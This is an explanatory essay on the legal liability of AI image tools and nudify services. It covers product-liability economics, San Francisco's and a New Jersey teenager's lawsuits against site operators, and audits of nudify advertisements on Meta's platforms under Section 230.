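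Tort suits could be worse than a statute in one respect, because a statute at least describes what it forbids. A company that owes "reasonable care" has to guess what a jury will think, and the cautious choice is to block more. But a court can limit a claim to sexual images of a real, identifiable person who did not consent. Such a claim would be close to the earlier Minnesota law, except that the law was about sharing images. Allowing a claim over an image that the person who made it never showed to anyone would go further than the Minnesota court did.

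Masnick thinks it is absurd for xAI to try to shift the blame by suing a user for doing something that the company built the tool to do and that its chief executive had promoted.

Shavell's tests also suggest that liability for users alone would not deter enough of them. Users know what they are doing, so liability would fall on the right people. But a 15-year-old has no money to pay damages, an anonymous account is hard to trace, and suing thousands of users costs more than suing one company. Even by xAI's figures, there were about 300 reports for each arrest. That ratio is a rough guide, because investigations take time and the complaint's totals don't separate images made with Grok from other material.

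Finding the user can also depend on the toolmaker. One complaint against xAI concerns a Wyoming man who allegedly used Grok to make more than 7,000 sexual images of his stepdaughter. According to the complaint, police asked xAI for the images and for information that would have helped identify him, but the company did not respond. xAI says the user is to blame, but if this is true, the company made it harder to catch him.

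The law can hold both the user and the manufacturer liable for the same injury, and economists have asked when it should include the manufacturer. Galasso and Luo summarise a model by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier in which customers use a product to injure third parties and cannot afford to pay the damages. Sometimes the best rule is for the manufacturer to pay whatever the customer can't. But holding only customers liable may be better if they differ greatly from one another, or know things about themselves that the manufacturer does not.

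Manufacturer liability gives the right result for a nudify service but an unfair one for a general image tool. Suppose 1% of the general tool's users each cause $5,000 of harm and can pay none of it. If the company has to pay and passes on the cost, everyone's subscription goes up by $50, and some harmless customers leave. If nearly every customer causes that much harm, as might happen with a nudify service, the price goes up by almost $5,000 and the service closes.

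But the unfairness arises only if the company, like a knife manufacturer, can't tell its customers apart. A company that runs an image model on its own servers receives every photo and request before it produces anything, so it has a chance to refuse the 1%. If a filter costing $10 per customer stopped nine-tenths of the harm, the remaining liability would be $5 per customer, and the subscription would go up by $15 instead of $50. This is the best reply to the camera comparison, but it doesn't work for a model that people download and run at home, because the developer never sees their requests and users can often remove the built-in safeguards.

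### When lawsuits drove suppliers away

The developer of a downloadable model is in some ways like the chemical company DuPont around 1990. Galasso and Luo, economists at the University of Toronto and Harvard Business School, studied what happened after patients sued DuPont over a product it had not made.

Vitek was the leading American producer of jaw implants. Surgeons found that the implants were breaking up and damaging bone, and in June 1990 Vitek went bankrupt facing many lawsuits. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each implant and had earned a few thousand dollars in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but doing so took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

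In a January 1993 letter that Galasso and Luo reprint, DuPont wrote to its customers about the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with implant makers. The company stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had already stopped, after similar litigation over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and they gave fear of lawsuits as the main reason.

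Galasso and Luo tested whether this held back new implants. They collected medical device patents that inventors applied for between 1985 and 1995 and searched the text to identify categories made up mostly of implants. Then they compared the change in implant patents after 1990 with the change in patents for other medical devices. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes trends that affected all devices equally. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose own failures could have discouraged inventors.

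Implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices. The fall affected large and small firms, and both valuable and minor patents. A drop in demand is an unlikely explanation, because the number of implant operations did not fall relative to other procedures. American firms also cut back more than foreign ones, which had better access to suppliers abroad. Although the lawsuits targeted the suppliers, the lost innovation was among their customers, and the suppliers' own patents on the plastics did not decline. The 36% figure comes from the 2019 draft, and the abstract of Galasso and Luo's published 2022 version also reports a large negative effect.

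They use a short model to explain why a supplier leaves altogether when it could charge more. Assume that the material costs nothing to produce, and that device makers, after paying their own development costs, value a unit of it at anything from 0 to 1. The supplier expects each unit to bring *l* in legal costs. At a price of *p*, a share 1 − *p* of the device makers will buy, so the supplier earns

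(*p* − *l*) × (1 − *p*)

The supplier's profit is highest when the price *p* is (1 + *l*)/2. With no legal risk (*l* = 0), the price is 0.5 and half the device makers buy. If *l* is 0.5, the price rises to 0.75 and only a quarter buy. If *l* is more than 1, no device maker would pay enough to cover the risk, and the supplier leaves the market. Legal costs add to *l* even if the supplier wins, as DuPont did. Companies that sold nearly all their plastic to other industries also lost little by leaving.

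Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which protects suppliers that take no part in designing or making the implant, provided the material itself isn't defective. Implant patents recovered over the next four or five years. No later surge made up for the missing patents, so Galasso and Luo think the inventions were lost, not just delayed. Their lowest estimate of the cost is $4.1 billion a year, a figure that doesn't fully account for the benefit of fewer faulty implants.

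They expect the same thing to happen where a large supplier serves many markets, its customers are small firms that could go bankrupt, and the risks are too uncertain to insure or settle by contract. They name AI as a likely example. A company that sells start-ups access to a general image model fits this description fairly well. A developer that gives its model away fits better, because it earns even less from a nudify app that someone builds with the model than DuPont earned from a jaw implant.

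The comparison fails on what the public would lose. When DuPont withdrew, it endangered the supply of materials for heart valves and pacemakers. If an image company stops its tool from making nude images of real people, the plaintiffs get what they wanted. The public would instead lose related uses that companies also block, such as trying on clothes or producing medical pictures, and open models that developers decide not to release. DuPont also could not make a plastic that worked in a heart valve but not in a badly designed jaw implant, whereas a company that runs its own model can often block one use and keep the others.

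Other research on liability and innovation is more encouraging. Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs tended to spend more on research. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) studied lawsuits against the companies that made the disputed products, following 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. During major litigation, a defendant became about 40% less likely to submit a new device of the disputed type to the Food and Drug Administration. The firms did not cut back on other types of device, their patenting did not slow, and new submissions recovered soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during or after the litigation were also safer than earlier ones.

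Federal rules also affected litigation. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that approval under the agency's strictest procedure overrides state product liability law, and lawsuits over devices approved that way dropped. The kind of immunity that Schwartzstein and Shleifer propose would therefore probably protect AI companies from many lawsuits, whether or not it made their products safer.

The later study is reassuring about suits against established companies, but the litigation lasted about seven years on average, which is a long time in AI, and we can't learn much about start-ups from its sample of 45 leading firms. Lawyers also advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit, since in some states the plaintiff can use the change as evidence that the old design was defective. A toolmaker given the same advice might delay adding a safeguard.

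Together, the two studies suggest that suing a distant supplier is riskier than suing the company that makes the finished product. xAI ran Grok, offered it to the public and displayed its pictures, so it resembles Vitek much more than DuPont. Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download, resembles DuPont more closely than xAI does, at least when someone else used the model to build the service that made the image.

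## Can courts reach the operators of nudify services?

The operator of a nudify service built on a downloadable model is easier to blame than the company that released the model, but usually much harder to find. Plaintiffs have sued operators directly in three cases. San Francisco sued the people behind 16 websites in August 2024. Meta sued a Hong Kong company in June 2025 over its advertisements for nudify apps. In October 2025, a New Jersey teenager sued the company she says runs the nudify service ClothOff.

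A plaintiff has to identify the operator, serve it with court papers, win a judgment and then enforce it. Any of these steps can fail if the operator is anonymous or abroad. Even so, most of the websites in the San Francisco case appear to have gone offline before the court entered any judgment.

### San Francisco's case against 16 websites

Punishing the users of a nudify service does not shut it down. In 2024 a juvenile court in Spain put 15 pupils on probation for a year over fake nudes of their classmates, but the tool they used was still online, as O'Brien and Hadero (2024) reported in *Boys are taking images of female classmates and using AI to deepfake*. The European Commission had said the service did not appear to fall under the EU's new online safety rules because it was too small.

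Victims often don't know which service to sue. Yvonne Meré, San Francisco's chief deputy city attorney, had read about a mother and her 15-year-old daughter who knew that a fake nude of the girl existed but not who had made it. "No individual, no website, no marking on that photo," she told NBC Bay Area, in an interview that the AI Incident Database republished. In Pennsylvania, more than a dozen parents and their daughters sued a private school and several unnamed AI companies over hundreds of deepfakes of at least 59 girls, according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*.

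San Francisco avoided this problem by suing under California's unfair competition law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practice. The city has to show that a website makes illegal images, but it doesn't have to match an image to a victim. According to the NBC report, fewer than 10 local governments in California can bring such a suit.

The word "unlawful" lets officials base a civil claim on violations of other laws. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) relies on 17 provisions of state and federal law. Four, mostly about disclosing intimate images without consent, apply to every defendant. The other 13 concern obscenity and CSAM and apply to the six defendants whose websites allegedly accept photos of children. Several of the 13 define federal crimes, which a city cannot prosecute.

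Many of these laws forbid disclosing or distributing an image, but a nudify website normally sends the picture only to the user who asked for it. The city argues that this counts as distribution, or that the website aids and abets users who pass the picture on. A defendant with good lawyers would contest both arguments, especially for pictures that the user never showed to anyone. As a fallback, the city argues that making the images is an "unfair" practice because the harm greatly outweighs any benefit.

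### Finding the operators

In 2024, San Francisco sued the owners of 16 nudify websites that together had more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. When it sued, the city did not know who owned six of the websites. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024) listed their five owners as "Does", the usual placeholder for defendants a plaintiff can't yet identify. The named owners were a Florida corporation based in a Los Angeles apartment, a New Mexico company, a British company with an office address in Norwich, two Estonian companies and a man in Estonia.

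David Chiu, the city attorney, told O'Brien and Hadero that his office would issue subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony. The owner of a nudify website may hide their name, but they need other companies to register the site's address, host it and collect payments, and these companies have customer records. Chiu's office traced some of the operators by contacting companies whose search engines or payment services the websites used, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*.

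By March 2025 the city had named the five Doe defendants, who included Richard Tang in Illinois, Gaofan Xu in China and two men in Spain. The complaint had grown to cover 22 websites, because the city had also found that some defendants ran more sites than it first thought.

On 30 May 2025 the court approved the first settlement. Briver, the New Mexico company, agreed to pay $100,000 in civil penalties and accepted a permanent injunction that bars it and its owners from running any website of this kind (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025). The city had asked for $2,500 per violation, so Briver paid the equivalent of 40 violations. Its two websites had about 5.5 million visits in the first half of 2024, which makes the penalty less than two cents for each of those visits. The injunction matters more than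 the penalty, because the owners would risk punishment for contempt of court if they opened a similar website under another name.

Tang has settled too. Chiu told Mantzarlis in February 2026 that the city had served eight defendants, including these two. He expected default judgments against at least three others, and the city was still trying to serve Xu. It is unclear whether the court has since entered the defaults.

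The city's success against these defendants depended largely on where they were. Briver and Tang, who settled, are in the United States. The three expected defaults are against one British and two Estonian companies, and Xu, whom the city could not serve, lives in China. A company in Tallinn with no American assets risks much less by ignoring an American court than an American who could lose a house or a bank account.

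The settlements also leave the main legal defences untested. Briver and Tang each had the chance to argue that Section 230 or the First Amendment protected their websites, and other operators could have learned from a ruling whether those defences would protect them too. Legal experts warned that the litigation could lead to broader First Amendment challenges, according to Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025). A default judgment won't settle these questions either, since the defendant doesn't appear in court to argue them.

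### The ClothOff lawsuit

The New Jersey plaintiff, who was 17 when she sued, says a classmate used ClothOff in 2023 to turn an Instagram photo of her at the beach into a fake nude. She and her parents filed the case in federal court and allege that ClothOff lacks the safeguards needed to prevent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), according to Mealey's *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into ‘Hyperrealistic’ Porn* (2025).

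She had sued the classmate first. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that at first she only wanted to know what had happened and which photos had been used. But her claims relied partly on federal child pornography statutes, and the people who might have answered her questions could be prosecuted under the same statutes, so they invoked their Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves.

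Vogt believes that existing law, including product liability, covers ClothOff itself. Other lawyers are less confident. Three Arizona women sued several men and companies in January 2026 over sexual videos that AI tools had made from the women's Instagram posts, and attorneys and legal experts told Axios that existing laws don't do enough (*Arizona women's deepfake lawsuit targets AI porn industry*, 2026).

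ClothOff told Fox News that using its service to create CSAM is "technically impossible" and that it blocks attempts to make images of minors or of people who have not consented. The second claim is hard to believe unless the service has some way to check for consent with the people whose uploaded photos it undresses.

It isn't certain who runs ClothOff. The New Jersey complaint names a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and two siblings in Minsk, Belarus, whom a Guardian investigation had linked to the service. San Francisco's complaint instead attributes several ClothOff websites to Sol Ecom, the Florida corporation with the Los Angeles address. The city alleges this "on information and belief", meaning that it believes the claim but does not yet have direct proof.

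Both complaints could be partly right. The New Jersey complaint alleges that several other nudify services use ClothOff's API, which lets other companies' software send work to ClothOff's. If so, ClothOff could be supplying the images for websites that look like its competitors, and shutting it down would affect all of them. Discovery might establish this, but a defendant who never appears in court will not hand over documents. The plaintiff could still subpoena ClothOff's business partners, as San Francisco did with companies that did business with its defendants.

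The lawsuit also targets the messaging service Telegram, which hosted bots that gave users access to ClothOff, according to India Weekly's *Teen sues 'ClothOff' developer over fake nude images*. Telegram is a well-known company, so it is much easier to find than ClothOff's operators. If Telegram removed the bots, users would lose one way of reaching ClothOff.

The plaintiff wants the court to make ClothOff delete all its images and shut down, but according to TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake*, even finding the defendants has been hard. The court does not appear to have issued a default judgment or any other ruling yet.

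### Delivering the papers abroad

A court generally can't rule against someone who hasn't had proper notice of the case. Plaintiffs usually notify defendants abroad through the Hague Service Convention, a treaty under which the plaintiff sends the papers to an official authority in the defendant's country, which delivers them. This can take months, and the treaty does not apply if nobody knows the defendant's address.

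In federal court, a plaintiff can ask the judge to approve another way to serve the defendant, as long as no international agreement prohibits it. The operator of a nudify website may have no office, but it probably has an email address for customers. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order Authorizing Electronic Service of Process* allowed a Shenzhen company to serve a group of defendants by email or by publishing the papers online. Judges don't always agree to such requests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiff’s Motion for Order Authorizing Alternative Service of Process* (2025) denied a doctor's request to serve a website's alleged publisher by email or social media in a defamation suit, though the doctor was free to ask again.

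A plaintiff who serves court papers by email can also win and later lose the judgment. In *Spam-Filtered Email Service Unwinds a $13M Default Judgment*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) describes a dispute over drain-cleaning tools in which a company had its $13 million default judgment undone because a spam filter had caught the emailed papers. An operator who never appeared in court could use the same argument to reopen a case years later, so a plaintiff is better off serving the papers in several ways at once.

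The court also needs authority over the defendant, which lawyers call personal jurisdiction. An American judge can't take a case against a Belarusian just because Americans can open his website. The plaintiff has to show a stronger connection, such as sales to customers in the state. This may be fairly easy to prove for nudify websites, because they charge for pictures and their payment records could show where the buyers live.

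### Closing a website without its owner

When a defendant defaults, the court can accept the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, but the judge still has to decide whether the alleged conduct broke the law and what order to make. Courts in the defendant's own country may decline to enforce the resulting judgment, and many countries refuse to collect another government's penalties.

San Francisco has therefore asked for an injunction that would also require domain registrars and registries, web hosts, payment processors and login providers to stop helping the websites once they learned of it. When the city sued, Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, told O'Brien and Hadero that Chiu faced "an uphill battle", but that such an order could close websites whose owners never came to court.

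A registry keeps the master list of website names with a particular ending, such as .org, and registrars sell the names to customers. If either suspends a name, browsers around the world can no longer use it to find the website. But the operator still has the software and can buy another name. A web host can switch off the server, and the operator then has to copy everything to a new one.

Payment companies can make it much harder for nudify services to earn money. Some of San Francisco's defendants allegedly took PayPal, Apple Pay or bank cards, but the city believes users of Tang's and Xu's websites paid in cryptocurrency, which doesn't require a payment company. Login providers can also help because most of the websites let people sign in with a Google account, and many also accepted Discord. Without these logins, the websites would have to register users themselves, as Tang's did with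 email addresses.

It is less clear that a court can order all these companies to help. An injunction binds the defendant and people who knowingly act with the defendant, and a registrar can argue that it only sold a domain name. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a California lawyer had won a default judgment over reviews on Yelp, and the trial judge ordered Yelp, which was not a party, to remove them. The California Supreme Court overturned the order against Yelp by four votes to three, and three of the four justices in the majority relied on Section 230. A web host could argue that Section 230 protects it too, since the nudify website is someone else's content.

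Suing such a company for damages is even harder. The plaintiff in *Doe v. Cloudflare* sued Cloudflare over intimate images on Facebook, which uses Cloudflare's services, and lost. Goldman explains in *Cloudflare Defeats Lawsuit Over Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) on Facebook* that the alleged wrongdoer was the plaintiff's ex-fiancé, so Cloudflare was only a supplier to a company whose service he had used. Cloudflare also could not remove the images from Facebook. A company that hosts a nudify website is closer to the harm and can cut it off, but could still invoke Section 230.

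San Francisco says that certain domain registrars and registries were willing to cooperate with its investigation without a court order. By March 2025, more than two months before the first settlement, 15 of the 22 websites in the city's complaint appeared to be inaccessible. The city does not say how many of them registrars suspended and how many the owners closed, perhaps after learning of the lawsuit. Either way, the city didn't have to wait for a judge, but registrars can refuse requests for voluntary help.

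The seven remaining websites belonged to Briver, which soon settled, and to Itai Tech and Defirex, two of the three companies that Chiu expected to default. An order against intermediaries would be most useful for closing the websites of Itai Tech and Defirex, because neither the lawsuit nor voluntary cooperation had yet done so.

In July 2026 Chiu sent letters to Apple and Google demanding that they remove 13 apps, eight from Apple's store and five from Google's. Most were advertised as face-swapping tools, but investigators found that they could also make fake nudes or put a person's face on explicit pictures, according to TechSpot. Chiu accuses the two companies of "aiding and abetting" illegal sales because they host the apps, process the payments and keep a share. Apple and Google have offices near San Francisco and could easily pay a penalty, so he doesn't face the difficulties he had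 with Xu, but he would have to prove that they share responsibility for what the apps do.

### Meta's lawsuit in Hong Kong

Meta avoided the problem of service abroad by suing Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind a group of nudify apps called CrushAI, in its home city of Hong Kong. According to a news report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta's complaint alleges that the company ran more than 87,000 advertisements that broke Meta's rules. Meta says that it repeatedly removed the advertisements and that Joy Timeline kept finding ways around its review process.

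As a plaintiff, an advertising platform has some advantages over a teenage victim. It has records of the advertisements and the accounts that bought them, and it can afford lawyers in Hong Kong. It can also sue over violations of its advertising rules, without having to prove that a particular picture harmed anyone.

But Meta is asking for much less than San Francisco or the New Jersey plaintiff. 404 Media reported that its stated aim is to prevent Joy Timeline "from advertising CrushAI apps on Meta platforms". Even if Meta won in full, the apps could keep making fake nudes and advertise elsewhere. Losing Meta's platforms would still hurt a business that depends on advertising to find customers. There is no public sign of an outcome yet.

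Meta also had its own reasons to sue, as journalists and members of Congress had been criticising it for carrying the advertisements. Whether Meta is itself liable for them is a separate question. The day before Meta announced the lawsuit, Indicator quickly found 13 active advertisements for a CrushAI website on Meta's platforms, and more than 100 for other nudify services. Meta removed them after Indicator reported them. It also announced a new system to detect such advertisements even when they contain no nudity, and said it would share information about the companies behind them with other platforms. These measures apply to every nudify service, so they could achieve more than an injunction against one advertiser. The senators' letter of November 2026 shows that the problem persisted.

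### Do closed services come back?

Operators can easily move a nudify service to a new web address. In May 2024, before San Francisco sued, the two defendants in Spain moved the "undress" feature of their website to a separate one. They assured customers that "everything's staying the same for you", including the prices. Over about a year, CrushAI used dozens of website names and hundreds of advertising accounts to get past Meta's moderators. San Francisco warns in its complaint that defendants whose websites have gone offline are likely to reopen them or start similar ones unless the court forbids it.

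ClothOff may be an example of a service whose operator reopened it at another address. In March 2025 the city reported that all the websites it attributed to Sol Ecom, including several under the ClothOff name, appeared to be inaccessible. After the New Jersey lawsuit began that October, TechCrunch found that ClothOff was still available on the web and through Telegram, although the two main app stores and most social networks had banned it. But the service may have become unavailable only in California, or the city and TechCrunch may have been describing websites with different owners.

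The number of closed websites is uncertain for the same reason. Meré said in 2025 that 11 of the websites the city targeted were "no longer in existence". Chiu gave the same number in February 2026 but said they had shut down "at least in California". A website that blocks Californians can still serve everyone else, and Californians can get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be elsewhere. Unless all 11 are offline everywhere, counting them as closed overstates how much the lawsuit has helped victims in other states.

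Nobody seems to have measured whether the lawsuits reduced the overall use of nudify services. San Francisco's first complaint gives a baseline of 200 million visits, but only for the websites the city sued over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 11 closed websites had 100 million visits and 70 million of those moved to competitors. Total visits would then fall by only 30 million. To measure the change in total use, researchers would have to follow the same group of services over time and include new addresses, Telegram bots and phone apps.

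Figures for phone apps suggest still plenty of demand. In April 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, searched Apple's and Google's stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress". The apps it found had 483 million downloads and more than $122 million in lifetime revenue, according to eWeek's *Apple, Google Face Scrutiny as ‘Nudify’ Apps Hit 483M Downloads*. These totals cover the whole time each app has existed, so they can't show whether use rose or fell after the lawsuits. Some people may have downloaded the apps for another purpose, such as swapping faces. When San Francisco sued in 2024, O'Brien and Hadero reported that the services in its complaint were not available in phone app stores.

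## Are platforms liable for advertising nudify services?

Many nudify apps find customers through ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both, bans ads for such apps and says it reviews every ad before it runs. Researchers still found thousands of the banned ads in 2026. San Francisco has threatened legal action against Meta, Apple and Google, but nobody appears to have sued any of the three over nudify services yet. The main obstacle to such a lawsuit is Section 230, which generally protects a platform from liability for other companies' ads.

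### What the audits counted

Between February and September 2026, at least 11,336 advertisements ran on Meta's platforms for websites that offer to undress photos of real people or put them in sexual videos. According to Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them and took no action against the other 1,616. More than half, 5,909, promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already written about and reported to Meta. Meta said that criminals had changed their tactics to get past its moderators. That is a weak explanation for advertisements that led to websites Meta had been warned about.

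Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reports more than 25,000 such advertisements in 2025, or about 2,100 a month. The 2026 count was roughly 1,600 a month, but the difference may not be a real decline, because Indicator's earlier work covered some phone apps as well as websites.

The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*, published in July, began with one advertising agency, GatherOne in Beijing. China blocks Facebook and Instagram, so Chinese companies that want to reach customers abroad generally buy Meta advertisements through one of eleven approved agencies. EU law requires platforms to disclose who paid for an advertisement, so the researchers could search Meta's public database for European advertisements that named GatherOne. They found 210 Facebook pages that had run 30,800 of these advertisements for face-swapping and other AI apps.

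The researchers then installed and tested the apps that were still available. Of the 210 pages, 43 had run more than 7,600 advertisements for apps that could put a woman's face on a naked or bikini-clad body or in a pornographic video. GatherOne's true figure is probably higher, because the researchers could not test apps that had already been removed from the stores and did not pay for subscriptions that might have unlocked more features. GatherOne said afterwards that it had stopped accepting new advertising accounts for nudify, face-swapping and "girlfriend" services.

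Meta has a financial reason to tolerate such agencies. About 19% of its revenue from China, or more than $3 billion a year, came from advertisements for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content, according to internal Meta documents that Reuters reported on in December 2025 and the Tech Transparency Project cites.

In September the same group checked the pictures in the advertisements and found 332 advertisements containing apparent CSAM, some of it made from photos of real children. Chiu (2026) wrote to Meta in *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that 182 of these led to apps the group had confirmed could "nudify" people or put them in sex videos. The group reported 129 advertisements while they were still running. Meta took at least a week to review the reports and said 73 of the advertisements did not break its rules. In some cases it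 removed one advertisement and cleared an identical copy.

AI Forensics, a nonprofit research group, explained in a November report how some of these apps get past the app stores' reviewers. The group examined an app on Google Play that offered new hairstyles and outfits. People who installed it directly from the store saw only those features, but people who arrived through a Meta advertisement could see a different web page inside the app, with tools for making sexual images.

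The researchers used configuration data from related websites to connect 444 app records, then searched Meta's advertising database for wording the network used. They found more than 84,000 matching advertisements since January, according to a Taiwanese news report, *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026). On 11 September, 27 of the 444 apps were on Google Play and 21 were in Apple's store.

These figures count different things, so they can't be added together or treated as competing estimates of one total. Indicator counted advertisements for websites. The July audit covered one agency's European advertisements for apps that the researchers had tested, and the September audit counted illegal pictures, whatever the advertisement was selling. Matching by wording finds far more advertisements, but some of them may promote apps with no sexual features. Only about 40 of the advertisements in Indicator's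 sample seemed connected to GatherOne, so Indicator and the July audit probably found mostly different advertisements.

None of the counts measures how many people went on to make a fake nude. One advertiser can run hundreds of nearly identical advertisements that hardly anyone sees. The audits are better evidence of how well Meta enforces its own rules.

In the November 2026 letter published by Senator Wyden's office, the senators compare the 84,000 advertisements AI Forensics found with the roughly 3,000 that Meta says it identified, and conclude that Meta counted only a fraction of the total. But Meta was counting advertisements linked to some 400 web domains that WIRED had sent it, while AI Forensics was matching wording. Meta may have missed most of the network, or AI Forensics may have included advertisements that weren't part of it.

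The senators have a stronger case when they ask about KeLing Technology, a Hong Kong company with apparent links to the network. Meta banned KeLing from advertising in 2025, and the senators ask how apparently related accounts stayed active for most of a year. They also ask when Meta learned that its advertisements were unlocking hidden features, and whether it warned other companies through Lantern, which technology companies use to share information. They asked for answers by 9 December. Meta's answers could help a future plaintiff prove what the company knew and when.

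### When a platform helps make the advertisement

An advertiser supplies the advertisement and Meta displays it, so courts normally treat it as someone else's content under Section 230. They generally do so even if Meta earned money from the advertisement or someone had warned the company about it.

A platform loses this protection for content it helped to develop. Judges ask whether it "materially contributed" to whatever makes the content unlawful. The best-known example is a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a website for finding someone to live with. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other states, held that Section 230 did not protect the website against housing discrimination claims over those questions. The court held that Section 230 did protect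 the website against claims over what users wrote in an open comment box.

Judges have often treated advertising tools as neutral. In 2009 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit against Google over deceptive advertisements for mobile phone services. Google's software had suggested keywords to the advertisers, but the judge considered it a neutral tool because honest and dishonest advertisers could use it equally well.

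Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, had more success against Meta over scam advertisements that used his likeness. He alleged that Meta's software optimised the appearance of advertisements to get more people to engage with them. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a federal judge in California let the case continue because it was unclear whether the software was neutral or had contributed to the content.

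*Bouck v. Meta*, from March 2026, concerns advertisements for a Chinese "pump-and-dump" scheme, in which fraudsters talk up a stock and sell their own shares before the price collapses. The plaintiffs allege that Meta's generative AI tools produced text and images for the advertisements. According to the law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), the judge considered these allegations stronger than Forrest's. Software contributes more to a fraud by writing a false claim than by adjusting how the claim looks. *AI Tools May 'Disrobe' Meta Of Section 230 Shield, Judge Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judge dismissed part of the case but found a factual dispute over whether Meta's tools had materially contributed to the "facially ridiculous" advertisements.

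Both judges assumed that the allegations were true, as they must at that stage, so neither has ruled against Meta on the facts. Other courts don't have to follow their rulings, and Katten points out that the Ninth Circuit may never endorse *Bouck*. Still, a factual dispute is enough for the plaintiffs to reach discovery, where they can ask Meta which parts of the advertisements its software generated.

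*Bouck* would be less useful to a plaintiff suing Meta over an advertisement for a nudify app. A fraudulent advertisement is illegal because of its content, so whoever writes the false claim contributes to the violation. An advertisement claiming that an app can generate nude images of a classmate may be accurate, and the harm comes later, when a customer uses the app. The plaintiff would have to show that the advertisement was itself illegal, as one containing CSAM would be, or that Meta's tools had encouraged illegal use of the app.

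One GatherOne advertisement offered an AI companion that could look like a "friend, crush, colleague". If Meta's software had suggested that line, the company would struggle to argue that the software was neutral. But nobody appears to have shown publicly that Meta's tools generated text or images for a nudify service's advertisement.

The apps in which AI Forensics found hidden features seem to have used referral information to recognise people who came from Facebook or Instagram. A plaintiff could therefore also argue that Meta's advertising system helped to unlock the illegal tool. A judge would probably reject this argument if honest advertisers receive the same information to measure their campaigns. It would be stronger if Meta knew how the apps used the information and helped them anyway.

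### No appeal until after the trial

If a federal judge in California rejects Meta's Section 230 defence, Meta generally has to go through a trial before it can appeal. This follows from the Ninth Circuit's 10 August decision in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), which combines thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram encourage addiction and fail to protect young users. The trial judge had ruled that Section 230 barred some of the claims and allowed others to continue, and Meta appealed before a final judgment.

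Courts allow an appeal before final judgment only for a narrow class of rulings. The ruling must conclusively decide an important question, the question must be completely separate from the merits of the case, and an appeal after final judgment must come too late to be effective. Meta argued that it met the last condition because Section 230 gave it a right not to be sued at all, which an appeal after trial couldn't restore.

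The judges disagreed, holding that Section 230 is a defence to liability, which a company can still raise on appeal after losing at trial. They wrote that when Congress wants to protect someone from the lawsuit itself, it "knows how to say so unequivocally". The Tenth Circuit, the only other federal appeals court to have addressed the issue directly, reached the same conclusion in 2016. Meta's appeal also failed the other two conditions, because the trial judge had said she was willing to revisit the Section 230 question and answering it required examining each plaintiff's allegations.

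The decision should make companies more willing to settle. In an invented example, a platform faces a $100 million claim. Discovery and trial would cost it $20 million, and it has a 50% chance of losing at trial and a 60% chance of persuading an appeals court that Section 230 bars the claim. If it could appeal first, it would have a 40% chance of facing a trial with an expected cost of $70 million, so the case would cost it $28 million on average. If it can't appeal until after the trial, it spends the $20 million regardless and has a 20% chance of owing the $100 million after losing both the trial and the appeal, so the average cost is $40 million. The platform should therefore be willing to pay $12 million more to settle.

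The $12 million is 60% of the cost of discovery and trial, and it would be the same whether the claim were for $10 million or $1 billion. A small discussion forum facing a modest claim will therefore feel the pressure more than Meta. The example also leaves out the embarrassing documents that discovery can produce, which may matter more to Meta than the lawyers' fees.

Later that August, Meta reached a $17 billion settlement with a coalition of state attorneys general. The Ninth Circuit had dismissed Meta's appeal and denied as moot its emergency request to postpone the trial during the appeal. Given the timing, losing the appeal may have pushed Meta to settle, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The settlement did not satisfy the states, and two months later nearly every state attorney general was asking Congress for stronger protections for minors, according to Law360's *State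 AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

The rule has exceptions. A trial judge can permit an early appeal, though the judge in this case refused Meta's request for one. State courts, where officials often prefer to sue, also have their own rules about appeals.

### Suing Meta over nudify advertisements

Rhode Island's lawsuit against Meta is probably the nearest thing to a suit over nudify advertisements. The state sued in its own court in October 2026 (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). It alleges that Meta profited from scam advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and also helped to create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). The second allegation matters because Section 230 doesn't protect Meta's own content. Rhode Island is the first state to bring such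 a case, though Santa Clara County in California filed a similar one earlier (Now 93.3, 2026, *RI Attorney General Neronha Sues Meta For Fraudulent Advertisements*).

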